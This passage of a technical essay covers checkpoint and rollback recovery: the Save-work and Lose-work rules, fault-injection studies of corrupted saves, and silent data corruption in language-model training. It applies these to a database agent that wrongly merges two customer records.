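In the pointer example, the algorithm works backward, marking the use of the pointer, the overwriting, the start of the clearing, and then the non-deterministic event with the unlucky result. If that event is transient and has another result that avoids the crash, the algorithm stops marking there, and the program can safely save just before the event. If the event is fixed, the algorithm continues marking further back under step 3.

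Generic recovery from propagation failures is therefore guaranteed to be possible if and only if the program never commits on a dangerous path (the Lose-work theorem). The position of the crash relative to the last transient event matters, not the position of the original bug.

When processes exchange messages, a received message can be fixed or transient. If the sender saved its state after composing the message, it will send the same message again after a rollback, so the message is fixed for the receiver. The message is transient only if the sender would have to repeat a transient event of its own before sending it. When a second model supervises an agent, the supervisor's verdict will therefore be the same after a rollback if it was saved, but may change if it was not.

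Nobody can run the algorithm on a real program, because it needs a complete list of the program's crashes. Lowell and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with such a list could probably fix the bugs instead. The algorithm is useful for showing which ways of saving state are risky.

### Programs that cannot follow both rules

The Save-work and Lose-work theorems conflict when a visible event lies on a dangerous path. Save-work then requires a commit between the last non-deterministic event and the visible event, but Lose-work forbids any commit there.

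The Keller merge has this structure. Lowell and colleagues assume that a program detects its fault and crashes before it produces wrong output. The agent doesn't do this, so the monitor's alarm has to take the place of the crash. If nothing after the decision to merge at 10:02 could have prevented the alarm at 10:12, the dangerous path covers those ten minutes, and the invoice goes out during that time. Save-work requires a save before the invoice so that a restarted agent doesn't send something that contradicts it, but that save would also preserve the decision to merge.

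Some recovery methods make the conflict certain. If a system saves or logs the result of every non-deterministic event, a restarted program follows the same path to the same crash. An agent framework that records every model response and replays the responses after a restart would recover well from a power cut, but it would also repeat any wrong decision the model had made.

Other programs break the Lose-work rule no matter how they save. If a bug occurs on every run with the same input, no transient event separates the program's starting state from the crash, and the starting state always counts as saved. In tests, Lowell and colleagues found that the two rules usually conflict when the fault is in the application itself.

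### Rerunning a language model from a saved context

Rollback can help an agent only if its model makes a different choice the second time. What follows applies Lowell and colleagues' distinction to language models, which they did not consider.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. If the software always picks the most probable word, the same context should give the same output, so a rollback to that context should reproduce the mistake. If the software draws words at random according to their probabilities, the draw is formally a transient event. Under the marking rules, a save before the draw is then acceptable if at least one possible outcome is safe, even if that outcome has a probability of one in a thousand. But a designer needs to know how probable a safe outcome is, which depends partly on what the saved context contains.

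Several studies have found that a mistake in the context makes similar mistakes more likely. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six small models on tool calls and program repair. When the context contained a failed call and its error message, the models were more likely to make the same call again. Over a fixed set of four candidate actions, the probability of repeating the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Most of the effect came from the models' tendency to copy the call's text, and an instruction not to repeat the call didn't reduce the effect.

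Larger models are less affected by a wrong draft in their context. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models hard problems, each with a wrong draft solution, and asked them to check the draft first. On four sets of competition mathematics problems, GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, lost between 27 and 38 percentage points, while GPT-5's results ranged from a gain of one point to a loss of six. In further tests on open models, telling the model that the draft was wrong did not remove the effect.

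Random sampling does not fully solve the problem, because a mistake in the context can also narrow the range of answers. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) found that models shown one solution tended to converge on it and explore fewer alternatives, even when that solution was correct and others existed. Accuracy fell further as the same mistake appeared more often in the conversation.

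The size of the effect in working agents is uncertain. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, analysed a vendor's results on a set of software-repair tasks, where an agent solved 76.1% at the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If the attempts were independent, it would have solved 98.6% within three. Yang attributes the gap to failed attempts left in the context and recommends always clearing the context before a retry. However, tasks that an agent fails once are harder than average, which also lowers the success rate of retries. In Yang's own comparison, an agent that started afresh each time solved 49.5% of tasks within five attempts, compared with the 86.7% expected if attempts were independent. The gap in the vendor's results could therefore come from the context, the difficulty of the tasks, or both.

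Together, these results suggest that sampling from a context that contains the mistake can repeat it almost every time, even though each rerun could avoid it. For example, if each rerun had a 0.9 probability of repeating the mistake, there would be a 35% chance that ten reruns all repeated it. With a probability of 0.5, the chance would be 0.1%.

Rerunning until the monitor accepts an output can also let many mistakes through. If 90% of attempts are wrong and the monitor misses one wrong attempt in ten, then 10% of attempts are correct and accepted, and 9% are wrong and accepted. Nearly half of the accepted outputs are therefore wrong, even though the monitor catches 90% of mistakes.

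Restoring a context from before the mistake may not be enough to prevent another failure. In Gumaan's tests, deleting the failed call and trying again made exact repeats 2.6 times as common as leaving it in, because a deterministic model produces the same call when given the same context. Task success did not change. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) reports that a fresh context changed how agents failed but did not make them succeed more often. Rolling back the database or the context doesn't remove the bad rule about namesakes, which is in the model's weights. The arrival of the second Maria Keller's form is a fixed event, so the form will come back after the rollback, and the model will probably merge the records again.

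Something therefore has to change before the agent resumes. Lowell and colleagues suggest raising a limit such as disk space after a failure, so that an event bound to fail can succeed. For an agent, the software can replace the failed call in the context with a short description of the failure. In Gumaan's tests, this removed 76% of the increase in repetition. For the Keller merge, the safest change is to hold that form for a clerk.

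### How often the newest snapshot is corrupted

To see how the snapshot interval and the detection latency interact, suppose the database server saves a snapshot every *T* minutes and the detection latency is exponentially distributed with mean *L* minutes. The chance that a fault is still undetected after *u* minutes is then e^(−*u*/*L*).

1. A fault is equally likely to take effect at any moment between two snapshots, so the wait *u* until the next snapshot is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *T*.
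2. The newest snapshot is corrupted if the alarm comes after that next snapshot, which has probability e^(−*u*/*L*).
3. Averaging this over all values of *u* gives

chance that the newest snapshot is corrupted = (*L*/*T*)(1 − e^(−*T*/*L*))

If the server keeps *k* snapshots, they are all corrupted only if the alarm comes at least *k* − 1 further intervals later. This multiplies the chance of having no clean snapshot by e^(−(*k*−1)*T*/*L*).

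The table uses an invented mean latency of 10 minutes. The last column adds the invented assumption that 5% of faults are never detected and so never rolled back.

| Interval | Snapshots kept | Newest is corrupted | All are corrupted | Rollback cannot repair the data, with 5% never detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 1 | 17% | 17% | 21% |
| 60 minutes | 2 | 17% | 0.04% | 5.0% |
| 5 minutes | 1 | 79% | 79% | 80% |
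| 5 minutes | 12 | 79% | 0.3% | 5.3% |
| 5 minutes | 24 | 79% | 0.001% | 5.0% |

Frequent snapshots make the newest one less trustworthy, because it is likely to have been taken between the fault and the alarm. Keeping several snapshots solves this if they go back far enough. Two hourly snapshots are better than 12 five-minute ones because the older of the two is always at least an hour old when the server uses it, while the oldest of the 12 may be only 55 minutes old.

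Once the history is long enough, detecting more faults helps more than saving more snapshots. Going from 12 five-minute snapshots to 24 lowers the last column from 5.3% to 5.0%, while halving the share of undetected faults lowers it to 2.8%. A team in this position should therefore focus on improving the monitor.

These figures depend on the assumptions that faults occur one at a time, that snapshots are instantaneous, that every snapshot taken after a fault contains the damage, and that staff can tell which snapshot is clean. The model also counts a snapshot as clean if it contains no wrong data, although the pointer example shows that a program can restart from clean data and fail in the same way.

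The assumption that detection latency is exponentially distributed matters most. *Coping with silent errors in HPC applications* notes that it is very hard to make assumptions about this distribution. Suppose the mean is still 10 minutes, but 95% of faults have a mean latency of 3 minutes and the other 5% have a mean of 143 minutes. The chance that all 12 snapshots, taken five minutes apart, are corrupted then rises from 0.3% to 3.3%. A team should therefore base the length of its history on the slowest detections it has recorded, not on the average.

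Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013) examined the same trade-off for supercomputers in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*. A standard formula balances the time spent saving against the work lost in a rollback by setting the interval between checkpoints at about √(2*Cμ*), where *C* is the time one checkpoint takes and *μ* is the mean time between errors. Aupy and colleagues proved that detection latency doesn't change the best interval if the machine keeps every checkpoint, because the latency adds the same average delay to each error whatever the interval.

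The result changes when storage is limited. Aupy and colleagues considered a ten-day job on a machine that has an error every 8.8 hours on average, detects it about 17 minutes later, and keeps three checkpoints. If each checkpoint takes ten minutes, the formula gives an interval of about 100 minutes, and the job has a 1 in 2,617 chance of losing every clean checkpoint. If faster storage cuts the time to one minute, the formula gives an interval of less than 35 minutes, and the chance rises to 1 in 2. Reducing that chance to 1 in 10,000 requires an interval of about 111 minutes, which raises the share of machine time wasted from under 10% to 15%. Faster saving is therefore dangerous if it leads a designer to shorten the interval without keeping more checkpoints.

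### Checking state before saving it

Lowell and colleagues recommend that programs check their own data often, especially just before each commit. A program that finds corrupted data should stop at once instead of saving it. For the database agent, the server could compare every merge since the last snapshot with the payment provider's customer numbers, and block the save if any don't match.

If the check is perfect, every checkpoint saved right after a passed check is clean, and the designer can delete the older ones. But checking takes time. Aupy and colleagues calculate that when a check takes 20 seconds and a checkpoint takes ten minutes, it is best to check more than once per checkpoint, because earlier detection leaves less work to repeat. When a check takes 100 seconds and a checkpoint takes 6 seconds, it is best to check only at every third checkpoint. A false alarm also blocks a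 good checkpoint and leaves a gap in the history, so the system should alert someone whenever it refuses a checkpoint.

Checks are rarely perfect. *Partial Detectors Versus Replication To Cope With Silent Errors* (Benoit, Herault and colleagues, 2025) considers numerical errors that start too small to detect and grow as the computation continues. A check just before a save can miss an error that has only just occurred. The paper's simplest solution is to keep two checkpoints. If the longest possible detection latency is known and the checkpoints are far enough apart, a successful check confirms the newer checkpoint, and the program can replace the older one. If the check fails, the program returns to the older checkpoint, since the newer one may be corrupted.

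The same idea works for business data if mistakes are always found within a fixed time. If every wrong merge were found within a month, a snapshot from 1 March would be trustworthy once 1 April had passed without an alarm. But some wrong merges may never be found, and Benoit and colleagues emphasise that without a limit on how long detection can take, nobody can know whether the final result is valid.

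The paper compares this method with replication, which repeats a computation until two results agree. Replication needs no knowledge of the application, but it assumes that two errors never produce the same wrong result. That assumption is reasonable for flipped bits but not for a wrongly learned rule, which can produce the same wrong merge every time.

### Choosing the scope, interval and history

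Saving less can also help. Lowell and colleagues point out that a program that saves only the data it cannot reconstruct has to recompute the rest after a failure, and may avoid the bug the second time. The database agent has to save incoming forms, orders and clerks' approvals, but it can rebuild its context and working notes, including any note that the two Kellers are one customer.

This is application-specific recovery, and it takes programming effort because somebody has to decide what each piece of data is for and revise the list whenever the program changes. The agent also takes longer to restart, and it must save anything a customer has already seen, or it will break the Save-work rule.

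The distinction between fixed and transient events helps a designer decide what to log. Logging a fixed event, such as the arrival of a form, loses little because the form would be the same after a restart. Logging a transient event, such as a model's response, gives up the chance of getting a better one after a restart. The designer can therefore log all inputs immediately and save the model's responses only when a visible action is about to depend on them.

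Saving less often reduces the number of commits that can fall on a dangerous path, but it increases the work lost. With a long history, a rollback to the newest clean snapshot discards on average half a snapshot interval plus the detection latency. In the example above, that is 12.5 minutes of work with five-minute snapshots and 40 minutes with hourly ones. When storage is cheap, frequent snapshots with a long history are better than infrequent ones.

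A long history takes up storage, and someone has to find the newest clean snapshot in it. If corruption never disappears once it enters the data, staff can test the middle snapshot, discard the half that cannot contain the answer, and repeat. For 30 days of snapshots taken every five minutes (8,640 in total), this takes at most 14 tests. Staff need a reliable way to recognise the damage, such as looking up the two Kellers by their payment numbers.

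Snapshots can be spaced unevenly. A server could keep 12 five-minute snapshots, 24 hourly ones and 30 daily ones. These 66 copies reach back a month, and undoing a recent mistake still loses little work. If staff discover a mistake after a week, undoing it could lose up to a day of good work from before the mistake, in addition to the week since. Aupy and colleagues suggest further research on keeping some older checkpoints.

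### Delaying visible actions

The remaining option is to delay the visible event so that the monitor has time to detect a fault. If the company holds every invoice before sending it, the agent can postpone the commit that Save-work requires, and an alarm during the delay stops the invoice from going out. With a mean latency of 10 minutes, a 30-minute delay lets the monitor catch 95% of the faults it will ever detect. Because it never detects 5% of faults, about 10% of faulty invoices would still go out, compared with all of them if there were no delay and no check before sending.

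A delay of 60 minutes lowers that figure to about 5%, and longer delays barely reduce it further. But every customer has to wait, including the large majority whose invoices are correct. A company can limit this by delaying only the actions that depend on a recent merge. Delay isn't an option for a vehicle, because a late decision to brake may be as harmful as a wrong one.

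## Fault injection in conventional software, layer by layer

A recovery mechanism that frequently saves a program's entire state may also save the corruption caused by a fault. Chandra (2000), in *An Evaluation of the Recovery-Related Properties of Software Faults*, measured how often this happens. He and his supervisor, Peter Chen, injected tens of thousands of faults into three ordinary programs and the operating system beneath them. None of the programs had a learned component, so the rates do not carry over to an agent, but the differences between software layers and between ways of saving state are more likely to.

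### Three programs and eight kinds of fault

The programs were nvi, a text editor of about 87,000 lines; Postgres, a database system of 327,000 lines; and oleo, a spreadsheet of 53,000 lines. They ran on FreeBSD 2.2.7, a 1990s version of Unix. Each program ran a recorded task. Nvi received about 8,000 keystrokes logged while someone wrote a paper, Postgres ran banking transactions, and oleo rebuilt the budget of a grant proposal.

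At a random moment in each run, a timer set off one of eight kinds of fault:

- a flipped bit in the stack, the memory that holds a function's temporary data
- a flipped bit in the heap, which holds longer-lived data
- the release of a block of memory still in use
- a loop that runs once too often or too seldom
- a variable without its proper starting value
- a loop that runs at most once because an "if" has replaced a "while"
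- a skipped statement
- a result stored in the wrong variable

Only 3–4% of the runs with injected application faults crashed or finished with a wrong result. Chandra repeated the injections until he had 50 of these failed runs for each kind of fault, or 400 for each program.

He compared three recovery systems. Application-specific recovery used what each program already offered: the editor's save command and auto-save, the database's commit at the end of each transaction, and the spreadsheet's save command, which the recorded user gave four times. Generic recovery used Discount Checking, a library that saves the whole program before every visible event. The third system, a low-frequency variant of generic recovery, also saved the whole program, but only when application-specific recovery would have saved.

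Because the timer was random, Chandra could not inject exactly the same fault three times, so he applied all three systems to a single run and examined what each had last saved before the crash.

For application-specific recovery, he checked for corrupted saves by comparing the files left by a crash with every version saved during a fault-free run. If they matched any version, he counted them as clean. For Postgres, he let the database undo unfinished transactions before comparing. For the two generic systems, he restarted the program from its last checkpoint with fault injection turned off, and counted the checkpoint as corrupted if the program failed to finish with the correct output. This test is more lenient because a checkpoint with damaged data can pass if the program overwrites that data before using it.

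### Saving often and saving everything

The table gives the share of faulty runs in which each recovery system saved corrupted state. The last column shows the runs that finished with a wrong result and raised no alarm. Chandra's totals include these runs in every column, but this table lists them separately.

| Program | Layer of the fault | Application-specific | Low-frequency generic | Generic | Undetected errors |
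|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editor | Application | 19% | 27% | 41% | 9% |
| Database | Application | 1% | 11% | 34% | 6% |
| Spreadsheet | Application | 1% | 3% | 27% | 22% |
| Editor | Operating system | 2% | 5% | 18% | 0% |
| Database | Operating system | 1% | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| Spreadsheet | Operating system | 4% | 2% | 3% | 0% |

With application faults, generic recovery did worst for all three programs, apparently more because it saves often than because it saves everything. The low-frequency variant separates these two effects, since it differs from application-specific recovery only in how much it saves and from full generic recovery only in how often. For the spreadsheet, saving everything added 7 corrupted saves in 400 runs, and saving more often added another 97. The increases were 41 and 91 for the database, and 33 and 55 for the editor.

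An extra set of runs with the editor complicates this. In these runs, Chandra raised the save frequency first, by calling the editor's own save routine before every visible event. That added 25 corrupted saves, and switching from the editor's routine to whole-program checkpoints added another 80. The two effects evidently reinforce each other, since frequent small saves and infrequent complete ones each did modest harm, while the combination did much more. Chandra concluded that the editor's results did not show which factor was worse.

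The database did well under its own recovery system because it checks its data thoroughly, undoes unfinished transactions after a crash, and commits so rarely that a fault often took effect after the last commit. But under generic recovery, its rate was not far below the editor's. In 50 runs with a flipped bit in the heap, generic recovery saved corrupted state 44 times and the other two systems never did. The database's checks were apparently fast enough to stop a bad transaction from committing, but too slow to catch the corruption before the checkpoint that preceded the next output.

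The spreadsheet's 1% understates its failures, because the program had few internal checks and nothing triggered recovery in 22% of its faulty runs. When such runs count as failures too, application-specific recovery failed in 23% of the spreadsheet's faulty runs, 27% of the editor's and 7% of the database's. Generic recovery failed in 49%, 49% and 40%, respectively. Chandra compares the database's 7% with an experiment by Diamantino Costa and colleagues on Oracle, another database system, in which 5% of the faults that took effect corrupted data.

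Faults in the operating system did less damage because they lie below the recovery layer. They can enter a checkpoint only after reaching the program's own data, mostly through system calls (the program's requests to the operating system), and the operating system often crashed before that happened. The editor made about 147,000 system calls per run and the database 65,000, which probably explains some of the gap between 18% and 3%.

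The company with the customer database can therefore expect its snapshots to work well after the server's operating system crashes, but much less well after the agent makes a mistake.

Chandra gave each kind of fault equal weight in all these averages, and a different mix could make the 41% much higher or lower. With the editor, generic recovery saved corrupted state in none of the 50 runs with a flipped stack bit and in all 50 with memory released too early. The ranking depends less on the mix, because generic recovery saved corrupted state at least as often as application-specific recovery for every kind of application fault in all three programs.

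### Faults inside the recovery mechanism

With operating-system faults, generic recovery saved corrupted state in 14 of the spreadsheet's runs, and application-specific recovery did so in 17. These results look wrong, because generic recovery saves more data more often and so should save any damage that application-specific recovery saves.

Chandra and Chen later examined the runs that broke the pattern. In each, the operating system had gone wrong while the spreadsheet was writing the file that application-specific recovery depends on. Discount Checking avoided the problem because it saves through a memory-mapped file, which relies on less of the operating system's file-handling code. Chandra's dissertation offers another explanation, that the test was lenient. If the program later overwrites the damaged file with correct data from memory, the restarted run finishes correctly and the damage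 does not count. If this explanation is right, the difference comes partly from the measurement. A gap of three runs in 400 is too small to rank the two systems.

The anomaly shows that the recovery mechanism can also have a fault, which can spoil a checkpoint even when the program is working correctly. If the routine that takes snapshots of the customer database skips one table, the agent and the live data are unaffected, and the company discovers the missing table when it needs the snapshot.

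Recovery code has many bugs of its own. Gao and co-authors (2018) collected crash recovery bugs in distributed systems and found that 38% of them put a machine out of service and 21% caused failures involving data. According to *Paper review. An Empirical Study on Crash Recovery Bugs* (2019), the collection contains 103 bugs from four widely used systems, and incorrect backups caused 17% of them. Jiang and co-authors studied 43 bugs, from four database systems, that could lose committed data or leave it inconsistent. Neither collection shows how likely a particular recovery is to fail, because neither counts the recoveries that worked.

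Recovery can also make a failure worse. In *Failure Recovery*, Guo, McDirmid and colleagues describe how it can spread a small failure from machine to machine until a whole cloud service is down. In one incident with HBase, a distributed database, a server crashed while reading a corrupted log file. Recovery resumed the interrupted task, and a server crashed again. Guo and colleagues propose that a system recover only when its observations show that recovery is safe.

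One way to find out whether a recovery will work is to rehearse it. *Pilot Execution* (Li, Cai and Lou, 2026) simulates a recovery inside the production system. On five distributed systems, this exposed 17 of 20 recovery failures and a previously unknown bug in the latest version of HBase. More simply, the company could restore a snapshot to a spare server every week and compare it with the order records. It should also interrupt some saves and restores halfway, by filling the disk or cutting the power, because an ordinary drill tests the recovery code only when everything else works.

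### Why another estimate exceeds 90%

Lowell and colleagues drew on some of the same experiments but reached a much bleaker result, concluding that the Save-work and Lose-work rules conflict for more than 90% of application faults. They measured something different from Chandra, who tested whether the last save contained damage and turned the fault off before restarting. Lowell and colleagues asked whether a program could avoid the crash after restarting, which also depends on whether the bug would strike again.

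Their calculation has three steps.

1. In fault-injection runs that crashed, the editor saved its state after the fault took effect in 37% of cases and the database in 33%. That leaves about 65% of crashes in which the last save came before the damage.
2. Studies of bug reports for Apache, GNOME and MySQL, three large open-source projects, found that only 5–15% of serious bugs depended on something likely to change after a restart, such as the timing of two processes.
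3. Generic recovery can succeed only if the bug is one of those 5–15% and the save came before the damage. At best, that is 65% of 15%, or about 10% of crashes. The other 90% cannot satisfy both requirements.

At the lower end of the range, 65% of 5% is about 3%, so generic recovery would fail for 97% of crashes. The calculation also favors generic recovery by assuming that no program saves its state between the chance event that leads to a bug and the moment the bug takes effect. The researchers had no realistic way to measure how often programs do this.

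Step 2 is the weak point because it applies the bug mix of three projects to two other programs, which Lowell and colleagues themselves call somewhat questionable. The bug reports came from Chandra's dissertation, where he classified 139 serious bugs. Of the 50 in the Apache web server, 36 did not depend on the program's surroundings, including one that crashed the server whenever somebody requested a very long web address. Seven depended on conditions that would outlast a restart, and the other seven on conditions that would probably change.

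However, this estimate is a share of reported bugs, which may differ from the share of failures. One bug may crash thousands more machines than another, and users can more easily report a crash they can reproduce, which would make repeatable bugs look more common than they are. But other researchers cited by Lowell and colleagues put the changeable share no higher than 29%. Even at 29%, generic recovery could succeed in at most 19% of crashes.

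For operating-system faults, they report failed recoveries in 15% of the editor's crashes and 3% of the database's. The editor's figure is lower than the 18% in the table mainly because they left out faults that release memory too early. Without those faults, the table's 71 corrupted saves in 400 runs become 52 in 350, or 15%. The agreement between the two analyses is therefore not independent confirmation.

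### A later test of partial recovery

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the three-way comparison on newer software. The closest test is in *Optimistic Recovery for High-Availability Software via Partial Process State Preservation*, by Jing, Mai and colleagues (2025), who again include Chen. Their system, Phoenix, restarts a crashed program from the beginning but preserves selected data from the old program's memory, such as the stored pages of a web cache. The developers choose the data, so this is application-specific recovery.

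Phoenix also checks for unfinished changes. Developers or a compiler mark the code that modifies the preserved data. If the program crashes while running that code, Phoenix discards the data and falls back on the program's ordinary recovery.

The researchers injected faults into two databases and two web caches, and collected 1,000 failures of each with the check and 1,000 without it. Without the check, Phoenix added corruption beyond any that ordinary recovery would have left in 26 of the 4,000 failures. In another 422, the program crashed again immediately after restarting, presumably in most cases because it had kept damaged data. Those would also count as corrupted saves under Chandra's test, which would bring the rate to about 11%. With the check, second crashes fell to 51 and Phoenix added no corruption, but it completed 3,287 fast recoveries instead of 3,578.

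These results support Chandra's preference for recovery designed around a particular program, but they qualify his point about how much to save. Phoenix kept an average of 88% of memory in the three programs for which Jing and colleagues measured it. They argue that most bugs lie in a small amount of complicated code, while most memory holds large data structures that simple, well-tested code manages. If so, a designer should worry less about how much data is saved than about which code can change it. For the database agent, the few records it has just edited would be riskier to keep than the thousands it has left alone.

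Jing and colleagues also examined 64 user-reported failures in six server programs, which partly answers the objection that injected faults may not resemble natural ones. Only eight (12.5%) had corrupted long-lived data, though with so small a sample the true share could be from about 6% to 23%. They selected failures with obvious symptoms, such as crashes and hangs, so the sample excludes silent mistakes like the Keller merge. Phoenix would not help with those, because Jing and colleagues define a correct recovery as one that matches ordinary recovery, and both Phoenix and ordinary recovery would restore a wrong merge that was already on disk.

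### How many injections a test needs

Someone who builds a recovery mechanism may want to claim that it saves corrupted state in fewer than 1% of failures. A test can support the claim without a single corrupted save, but only if it includes enough faulty runs. Suppose the true rate is 1%. The chance that *n* faulty runs contain no corrupted save is then 0.99^*n*, if the runs are independent. The chance falls to 5% when

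*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

A test with 299 faulty runs and no corrupted save shows with 95% confidence that at most 1% of faulty runs corrupt a save. If one save is corrupted, the same claim requires 473 faulty runs in total.

The number of injections needed is much larger than the number of faulty runs, because most injected faults have no effect. If 4% of injections produce a faulty run, as in the upper part of Chandra's range for application faults, getting 299 faulty runs takes about 7,500 injections. At 3%, it takes about 10,000. For operating-system faults, about 10% of injections produced faulty runs, so roughly 3,000 injections would be enough. Tightening the bound to 0.1% multiplies all these numbers by ten.

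| Result of the test | Upper bound on the rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| No corrupted save in 50 faulty runs | 5.8% |
| No corrupted save in 299 faulty runs | 1.0% |
| 3 corrupted saves in 400 faulty runs | 1.9% |
| No corrupted save in 4,000 faulty runs | 0.07% |

The first row corresponds to one kind of fault in one of Chandra's programs, where a result of zero is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%. The third row is his result for the database with application faults, where the observed rate was 1% but the true rate could be almost 2%. The last row corresponds in size to the Phoenix test with the check on, and its bound applies to added corruption.

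A supplier who reports no corrupted checkpoints in 1,000 injections may have seen only 30 or 40 faulty runs, which would be consistent with a corruption rate of 7–10% in such runs. The buyer should therefore ask how many injections caused a failure. Liu, Dai and colleagues report in *Fast, Transparent Filesystem Microkernel Recovery with Ananke* recovery without data loss in over 30,000 fault-injection experiments on a file system. That is a large test, but the upper bound it supports on the rate of data loss depends on how many of the experiments made the file system fail.

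The runs also have to be independent and resemble the failures that will occur in service. If a team injects one fault 299 times at the same point in the same task, it learns about only one case. Drawing faults, moments and tasks at random avoids this, but a team that knows some kinds of fault are more common in practice should inject those more often. The bound also depends on how much corruption the test detects. If the comparison misses half the corrupted saves, a clean result in 299 faulty runs supports an upper bound of 2% rather than 1%.

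## Fault injection and silent corruption in learned systems

Learned systems have weights, a kind of state that Chandra's programs lacked. There can be billions of these numbers, and training adjusts them a little at a time. A damaged weight usually still looks like an ordinary number, and nobody knows what it should have been, whereas a damaged bank record may break a rule that somebody can check. Researchers have injected faults at every layer of learned systems, from the processor to a car's throttle, but they usually measured the model's accuracy or the car's behaviour and rarely examined the contents of checkpoints.

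### Wrong results from faulty processors

Silent data corruption occurs when hardware returns a wrong result without an error signal. Radiation can cause it, but in large training runs the cause is usually a latent defect in a chip. Error-correcting memory doesn't catch a wrong multiplication, because the product was already wrong when it reached the memory. Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 training to silent corruption, and Google estimated one event every week or two for Gemini.

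In each training step, the program makes predictions for a batch of examples (the forward pass) and computes the loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are. It then works backwards to find how each weight should change (the backward pass). An optimizer uses the results, called gradients, to update the weights. The next step starts from the updated weights, so an error in one step can affect all later steps.

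In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because they produced silent errors. They trained the same model on each faulty machine and on a healthy one. The software they used gives identical results on any two healthy machines, so any difference came from the hardware.

First they compared the two machines after each part of the model's calculation and overwrote wrong values so that errors could not build up. Three of the 15 machines made no errors under these conditions, while the worst got 2.9% of the values wrong in one part of the model. Next they compared gradients and corrected the weights after every step. The error was at most 5.1% of the size of the true gradient.

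Finally, Ma and colleagues let the errors accumulate. The weights on the faulty machines drifted steadily from those on the healthy machine, but the loss curves were almost identical. One machine's weights matched the healthy machine's for about 450 steps and then quickly drifted away. The weights drifted at similar rates on most machines, although some machines made errors far more often than others. They infer that a hardware error pushes training onto a different path, and that the training problem then determines how fast the paths separate.

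A normal loss curve is therefore no evidence that a checkpoint is clean. Every checkpoint saved after the first lasting error is corrupted in the sense that its weights differ from those a fault-free run would have produced, but they are not necessarily worse. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model on question-answering tasks, most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. These models' answers differed from the healthy model's no more than if the training examples had been reordered. The exception was a machine whose loss spiked near the end of one task and whose model scored zero on the test, compared with 91% for the healthy machine's.

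A designer must decide whether the guard protects the exact weights or the model's performance. Comparing exact weights is better for finding a faulty machine, because any difference from a healthy machine's weights is evidence of a fault. The decision to discard a week of training is better based on performance.

Monitoring can also suppress the errors it is meant to detect. One machine rarely made errors when the researchers compared every part of the calculation, but it produced wrong gradients at every step when they compared only once per step. They attribute the difference to frequent comparisons leaving the processors less busy. Tests on an idle machine may miss faults for the same reason.

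### Which errors matter most

Researchers who study faulty machines can't choose where an error occurs, so others inject errors deliberately. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped bits in matrix multiplications while training small language models on a single graphics processor (GPU).

The effect of a flip depends on which bit it hits. Many models store numbers in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the digits. Flipping the last digit bit of 0.5 gives about 0.504, but flipping the highest exponent bit gives about 1.7 × 10³⁸. In the experiments, only flips in the exponent measurably worsened the loss.

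Almost all the lasting harm came from errors in the backward pass, which go straight into the weight updates. The harm also depended on how often the fault was active. After 1,000 steps, the loss was 4.30 without faults, 7.38 with one sensitive fault active at every step, 4.77 with that fault active at one step in ten, and 4.30 with it active at one step in 1,000.

Some errors caused gradient clipping, a common safeguard in training programs, to erase every gradient. Clipping limits the overall size *G* of the gradients by multiplying them all by *τ*/*G* whenever *G* exceeds a limit *τ*. If an error makes *G* infinite, this factor is zero, and the optimizer continues in the direction of earlier steps. Altenbernd and colleagues point out that when a run combines gradients from thousands of processors, one such error would waste all their work for that step.

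A language model uses numbers called queries and keys to decide which parts of the text to attend to. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that forward-pass errors in these numbers barely changed the loss when they occurred, but caused the largest differences in loss at the end of training. Errors elsewhere in the forward pass often caused a larger jump in loss that faded.

This seems to contradict Altenbernd and colleagues, who found forward-pass errors mostly harmless, but differences between the experiments may explain it. Xia and colleagues corrupted 100,000 values in each faulty step, flipping four bits in each value, and counted any final difference larger than the variation between fault-free runs, which was less than 0.0005. Altenbernd and colleagues injected faults in a much smaller part of the processor, and their fault-free runs varied by about 0.006. However, they saw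 enormous values in the attention calculation after some forward-pass errors, even when the loss stayed normal. Both studies therefore suggest monitoring values inside the model as well as the loss.

Injected bit flips may not resemble real defects. According to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), software injectors use hypothetical patterns of damage. To obtain more realistic patterns, the study used three million simulator-hours to inject faults into the logic gates of a modelled data-centre GPU.

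### Checks on the hardware during training

Altenbernd and colleagues detect harmful errors by watching for sudden jumps in the size of the weight updates, and repeat the last training step when they see one. They tested this over 10,000 steps, with a fault about every 100 steps. In their smallest model, the faults raised the final loss from 3.50 to 3.61, and repeating the suspicious steps brought it back to 3.50. The check slowed training by about 1%. Without the check, each fault set training back by 30 to 40 steps.

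This result is somewhat optimistic because the researchers turned fault injection off during the repeated step, whereas a permanently defective processor might make the same mistake twice. Repeating the step on another machine would remove that shared cause, but moving the state there takes time.

Xia and colleagues always calculate the queries and keys twice and compare short fingerprints of the results. This check misses an error that occurs the same way both times. For other forward-pass errors, they compare each worker with the median of the others. Their method slowed training by 1.65% to 6.76%.

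A program can check a matrix multiplication with a mathematical checksum, by adding an extra row and column and checking that the totals agree. This did not reliably detect errors when Ma and colleagues tried it on their faulty machines. Altenbernd and colleagues suggest that the errors arose outside the multiplication units, where comparing the totals could not reveal them.

Large training runs usually have many machines doing equivalent work on copies of the model, so a guard can check for faults by comparing their results. *SCOUT* (Wang, 2026) gives these machines identical inputs between training steps, has them repeat part of the calculation, and identifies any machine whose result differs from the majority's. This takes at least three machines, since with two a mismatch doesn't show which one is faulty. Wang acknowledges that a vote can't reveal an error that all the copies share.

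The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a training run in which one machine silently produced wrong arithmetic and the overall gradient size reached about a million. The developers isolated the machine and continued training. They consider hash checks, which are simple comparisons of short data fingerprints, important for preventing such failures.

### Bit flips while a model is answering

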